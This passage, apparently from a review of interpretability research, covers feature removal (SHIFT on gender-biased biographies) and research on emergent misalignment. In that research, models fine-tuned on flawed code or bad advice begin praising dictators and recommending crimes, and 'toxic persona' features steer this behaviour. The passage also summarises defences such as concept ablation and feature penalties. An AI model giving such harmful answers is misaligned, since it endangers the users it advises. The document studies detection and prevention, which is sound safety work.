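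Identifiability is a separate requirement from choosing the right rung. Suppose every positive review in a researcher's data is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant. An intervention may reliably make the model's output more positive, but no amount of such data can show whether it changes sentiment or topic. Joshi and colleagues describe a kind of SAE that learns from pairs of texts differing in some concepts. If the pairs vary enough, it provably recovers those concepts, apart from their order and scale, but it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. The proof covers only what the SAE recovers, so showing that the model uses a concept still requires an intervention.

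Their survey of published claims illustrates how hard it is to apply the ladder consistently. Language models annotated the claims under human supervision and agreed only moderately about how strong each one was. The share of claims that could be read as stronger than their evidence fell from 53.5% to 47% when the researchers allowed for phrases that may just be conventional, such as "the circuit". Papers about finding circuits had the highest average rate, at 64%.

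### Judging a method by its usefulness

Other researchers think that interpretability can do without most of this. Nanda and colleagues set out this pragmatic view in 2025. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose measurable tasks on which success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, then judge methods by how well they do on those tasks. On this view, a probe that catches harmful requests is useful whether or not it has found the model's true representation of harm. The view arose partly in response to measures such as reconstruction error, which can improve without making an SAE any more useful.

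The pragmatic view has had successes. Joshi and colleagues themselves mention that concepts extracted from a chess program helped grandmasters improve, and that directions in activation space can reliably induce refusal.

They reply that a task is informative about the ultimate goal only if whatever produced success on the task will also be present in the conditions that matter. A probe might succeed by detecting harmful intent or by detecting the style of the harmful examples, and the original test may not distinguish the two. Ruling out the second explanation is a problem of identifiability. Joshi and colleagues cite the failure of SAE probes as an example, arguing that the training data did not determine which features should generalise.

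But a practical test on shifted data exposed that failure, and a pragmatist would recommend such a test. A pragmatist can accept that the probe must work under new conditions and add them to the test. A developer who can collect realistic examples of the shift does not need to know which internal variable the probe has found.

The case for identifiability is stronger when such examples are unavailable, as with attacks that nobody has invented yet. The developer then needs some reason to expect the method to keep working. Joshi and colleagues say their framework can specify which assumption to check and what failure to expect if that assumption is false. They acknowledge that extensive testing partly answers the question of reliability, and that no one has yet checked whether their framework predicts failures. So far, they have mostly used it to explain known failures.

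### Prediction under controlled shifts

Two position papers from 2026 propose a test that both sides could accept. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation should predict how a model behaves when the data shifts in ways that preserve the proposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. They want researchers to state before the test when the model will generalise, when it will fail and what intervention would change the result. Lee and colleagues require claims about a network to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

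Lee and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a translation model that could represent either "doctor" or "male". Both interpretations would hold up every time the experiment was repeated on similar data, but a sentence about a male teacher would distinguish them. The neuron should be active if it represents "male" and inactive if it represents "doctor". The difference matters to a developer because a neuron that makes the output masculine whenever it detects a doctor is a source of bias, while one that detects a man may be working as it should.

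Lee and colleagues rate four families of current methods against these standards and find that none meets all three requirements. They judge probing to be reproducible but only possibly falsifiable or predictive, and SAEs to be not reproducible but possibly falsifiable and predictive. These ratings apply to whole families, and a particular probe or SAE could do better or worse.

Predictions also have to describe the network at the right level of detail. A 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, cited by Biderman and colleagues, followed circuits through training and across models of different sizes. The general mechanisms stayed consistent, but the components that carried them out changed considerably. Nainani and colleagues found almost the reverse when they changed the prompts. The same heads remained important, but the simple algorithm no longer described what the network did. An explanation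 that holds under one kind of change may therefore fail under another, so researchers need to say which kind they mean.

An explanation can correctly predict a model's behaviour without identifying what causes it. Biderman and colleagues cite the bracket classifiers of Li and colleagues as a case where studying many models confirmed a link between a mechanism and a behaviour. But some of the attention patterns that predicted use of the nesting rule did not help the models apply it, so the link was partly a correlation across training runs. To show that a mechanism produces the behaviour, researchers also have to predict what will happen when they intervene on it.

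A failed prediction can be equally hard to interpret. The explanation may have been wrong from the start, or it may have been right about familiar inputs but the network computed its answer differently on the shifted ones. Some heads in the bracket classifiers changed this way, so even an accurate account of what they did in training would have led to the wrong prediction. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to examine the network's activations on the shifted inputs as well as its answers.

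## Removing a misleading feature to change how a model generalises

In Lee and colleagues' example, a sentence about a male teacher would show whether a neuron represented "doctor" or "male". Sometimes no such sentence is available, because the wanted and unwanted features always occur together in the available data. But someone who recognised the unwanted feature inside the network could remove it and so change how the model behaves after a distribution shift. Researchers have tried this with a small classifier of professions and with language models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow task.

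### Male professors and female nurses

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced the method SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They tested it on Bias in Bios, which *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes as about 400,000 short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and the person's gender.

The training set contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Training for invariance could not have helped, because it needs at least two environments in which the relation between gender and profession differs. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* applies such training to the same dataset of biographies, but only after resampling it to create two environments.

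Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from the next-to-last layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, averaged over all the words of each biography. On the balanced test set, its answer matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender ("professor" for a man, "nurse" for a woman) 87.4% of the time. The four groups were the same size, so these figures imply that it correctly classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of female professors and male nurses.

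### Finding the features to remove

SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders to rewrite each activation x as

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε,

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is, b is a constant and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. To find out how much the classifier relies on a feature, a researcher could set it to zero and measure the effect:

IE = m(x | do(f = 0)) − m(x).

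Here m is the negative log probability that the classifier gives the right label, so a large positive effect means that the classifier relies on the feature to do well on the training biographies.

Rerunning the network for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from slopes. The simplest estimate multiplies −f by the slope of m at the feature's actual value. This can be badly wrong when the classifier is confident. Suppose a single feature with an activation of 2 raises the log-odds of the right label from 0 to 6. Removing it would lower the label's probability from 0.998 to 0.5 and raise m by 0.69. But m hardly changes when the probability is near 0.998, so the simple estimate is only 0.015. They use a slower estimate that combines the slopes at ten points between zero and the actual value. In this example it gives 0.85, which is too high but large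 enough that no one would overlook the feature.

This procedure left 67 features. For each feature, the researchers read passages of ordinary text on which it was most active and looked at which words became more or less likely when they ablated it. One feature responded to words about women in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so they removed it. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". In all, they judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the original biographies, leaving the language model's weights fixed.

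### What the removal achieved

The table gives results on the balanced test set. A classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time.

| Method | Answer matches profession | Answer matches gender | Accuracy on profession in the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier limited to 20 chosen concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
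| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Removing 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining did about as well as training on balanced data, even though it used no labelled examples of female professors or male nurses. The 20-concept classifier's only inputs were measures of how similar a biography was to words such as "hospital" and "tenure", and it relied on gender more than SHIFT did.

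The removal lowered accuracy on familiar cases (male professors and female nurses) from about 99% to 92.5%, calculated as before. Retraining raised it to about 95%. The classifier trained on balanced data also scored about 92% on these groups, so the original classifier had probably relied on gender for much of the lost accuracy.

The retraining also tests how much gender information remained. Gender still predicted every label in the retraining data, so the linear classifier could have learned to use it again. It mostly did not, which suggests that the 55 features had carried most of the gender information that a linear classifier could easily use. However, the language model's weights were fixed, so it could not learn to represent gender in a new way.

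Choosing features by human judgement gave the same average accuracy as choosing them by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data, but much better results in the worst group. When Marks and colleagues tried to judge individual neurons instead, they found almost none that they could interpret, and gave up.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" presents SHIFT as a method that doesn't require knowing the misleading signal in advance. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the researchers judged the features themselves and knew that the signal was gender. A better test would give the same 67 features to people who hadn't been told what the signal was. They would probably notice features for names and pronouns, but other misleading signals could be much harder to recognise.

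Later versions of SHIFT removed the human judge. *SAEBench* (2025) turns the method into an automatic benchmark for sparse autoencoders, and *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reruns the biographies experiment with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts. Both use information about gender to choose the features to remove. This makes it easy to compare autoencoders, but SHIFT was designed to work without that information.

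### Broad harm from narrow training

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a language model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes their experiment. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

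The fine-tuning data fit several rules. A model could produce the flawed code by learning only to write bad code, or by learning to behave like someone who wants to harm the user. Only the model's answers to questions about other subjects would distinguish the two, and the fine-tuning data contain no such questions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the features responsible. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, and fine-tuned copies of the model on flawed code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They kept the 1,000 features whose average activation on 44 test prompts rose most after fine-tuning, and tested these by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations. This left ten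 features that made the original model misaligned when added and made the fine-tuned models less misaligned when subtracted.

The strongest feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. The team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others were active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

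Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would be likely to give it. They suggest this character also behaves badly on other subjects. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models the other way brought them nearly back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

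The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning of misalignment. It was clearly more active after fine-tuning on data in which only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues caution that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief. The misalignment was also easy to undo, as fine-tuning on just 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%.

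### Projecting a concept out during training

SHIFT removes features from a finished classifier. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which instead removes unwanted concepts while the model learns. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inoculation Adapters* that the method projects the model's activations away from the unwanted concept on both the forward pass, which computes the answer, and the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) write in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it needs a sparse autoencoder for each model and people to interpret the autoencoder's features.

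The projection keeps only the first term of the formula for distributed alignment search, with the rows of Q now spanning the unwanted directions. It replaces each activation h with

h′ = (I − QᵀQ)h.

The part of the activation along those directions disappears, and nothing takes its place.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can change generalisation. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation stands for flawed code and the second for a villainous character. Training rewards the sum of the two, which has to rise by 1. Ordinary training moves the activation along (1, 1), the direction in which the sum rises fastest, and ends at (0.5, 0.5). If answers to unrelated questions depend only on the second coordinate, they become more villainous too.

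Now let Q be the single row (0, 1). The projection turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.5, 0), so the villainous character no longer helps to earn the reward. The projected gradient is (1, 0), and training ends at (1, 0). After the researcher switches the projection off, the model still does the task just as well, and its answers to unrelated questions have not changed.

Schreiber and Goldstein report that the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, with 24 and 32 billion parameters. They also say it offers a better trade-off between alignment and performance on the trained task than their own method of stopping training early.

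Nadaf tested a similar projection on a model with 14 billion parameters. He gave the model the same answer twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. He derived a set of "persona" directions from the differences between the activations, without using any misaligned model. Projecting these out during fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas projecting out the same number of random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data.

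This makes the fall to zero less impressive. Riché and colleagues point out that anything that stops a model from learning also prevents emergent misalignment, including setting the learning rate to zero. The comparison with random directions shows that the persona directions matter, but not that one can remove them without losing what the model was supposed to learn.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

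Riché and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the training data both a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one of their nine setups, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French and tested whether the model would learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average across the nine setups, concept ablation did worse than three kinds of alternative.

- Inoculation prompting instructs the model to misbehave during training and drops the instruction afterwards, so that the model has less need to learn the misbehaviour itself.
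- Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction during training, instead of removing it, for the same reason.
- Inoculation adapters, which Riché and colleagues invented, use a small set of removable weights that already produce the unwanted trait.

The margins of error were wide, and the ranking varied a lot between setups. Concept ablation did slightly better than inoculation prompting when prompts could not bring out the unwanted trait, for example because the model refused to produce hate speech.

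*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) argues that its method is more accessible because it changes only the training prompts. However, Riché and colleagues found that prompts resembling the original instruction, or even negating it, could bring the misbehaviour back.

A simpler method is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on flawed code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In the seven training runs where misalignment appeared, it usually emerged after the model had mostly learned the task. Stopping at the last safe point kept 93% of the task performance on average, but only 75% in the worst case. How well this works may depend on the task. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on medical data instead, early stopping avoided the related problem of untruthful answers in only 67% of cases.

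Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five other defences. They got the best overall results by mixing ordinary instruction data into the training data, choosing examples by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them.

These methods need different information. Early stopping requires a developer to test for misalignment during training, using questions from outside the training task. Kaczér and colleagues' method needs a misaligned model for comparison. SHIFT and Nadaf's projection need neither, but someone has to decide which features or characters are unwanted. If a developer can already test for the harmful behaviour, one of the simpler methods may be enough. Interpretability is more useful when nobody knows what the test should contain.

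### Whether the removed feature was the cause

When removing a feature changes how a model generalises, it is tempting to conclude that the feature caused the original behaviour. One objection is that a network may have several features that can do the same job. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, provide the best evidence about this. They used steering to select 20 features in a model with 8 billion parameters, then added a penalty to fine-tuning:

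penalty = λ · Σ max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is a feature's activation during fine-tuning and z₀ is its activation in the original model. This is the penalty for features that misalignment strengthens; they reversed the difference for features that it weakens.

Across six kinds of harmful training data, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average. Performance on the trained task fell by about 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalising random features did not work. With longer training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties.

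They then traced how the misalignment came back. It returned even when they froze all the layers after the penalised one, so those layers did not have to change. When they replaced the penalised layer's activations with the original model's as the model wrote its answer, the misalignment disappeared. The harmful signal was therefore still passing through that layer, but in directions that the 20 features did not cover. They searched the layer again and found more features that could steer the model, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.

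The 20 features could still have caused the misalignment in ordinary training. Suppose training can make a model misaligned through direction A or, more slowly, through direction B. Without a penalty, A grows first and causes the misalignment. If a researcher blocks A, B has little time to grow in a short run but can make the model misaligned in a long one. Both results are compatible with A having caused the misalignment in the original run, though the second shows that misalignment can occur without A. If B is also strong in a finished model, removing A may change nothing even if A was a cause.

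Steering has a similar limitation. Adding the toxic persona feature to GPT-4o makes it misaligned, which shows that the feature can produce misalignment, but not that fine-tuning produced it in the same way. Wang and colleagues have further evidence that fine-tuning acted through this feature, since it became more active in every misaligned model they examined and subtracting it reduced the misalignment. But the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions without more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. No single feature reproduced the pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models, so a combination of features probably caused it.

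People can also fail to recognise a misleading feature, or the autoencoder may not contain it. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, warn that an autoencoder is not guaranteed to have learned the concept a researcher wants to remove. Marks and colleagues' autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variation in activations unreconstructed, and a person reading feature descriptions would not see anything stored in this remainder, ε.

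Even with a perfect list of features, a person would still have to decide which ones to remove. Ablation can show that the classifier uses a feature for university towns, but not whether professors will still live in those towns in next year's biographies. The person has to judge that from other knowledge of the world. Gender was an easy choice because everyone agrees that it should not decide whether a biography describes a nurse. In other tasks, the person could easily remove a feature that reflects a stable cause, or keep a shortcut that looks reasonable.

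Finally, a feature may mix wanted and unwanted content. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the researcher removes the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), because the autoencoder has combined the villainous character with some of the code. The projected gradient shrinks from (1, 1) to (0.16, −0.12), and training has to move a distance of 5 instead of 1, to (4, −3), to raise the reward by 1. A short training run might therefore end before the model has learned most of the task.

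This could be why Nadaf's model failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Alternatively, the directions may have been exactly what he intended, but the model could give reckless advice only by adopting a reckless character. Then no better choice of directions would separate the advice from the character. Riché and colleagues' tests are more informative here, because a model can clearly speak French without being reckless.
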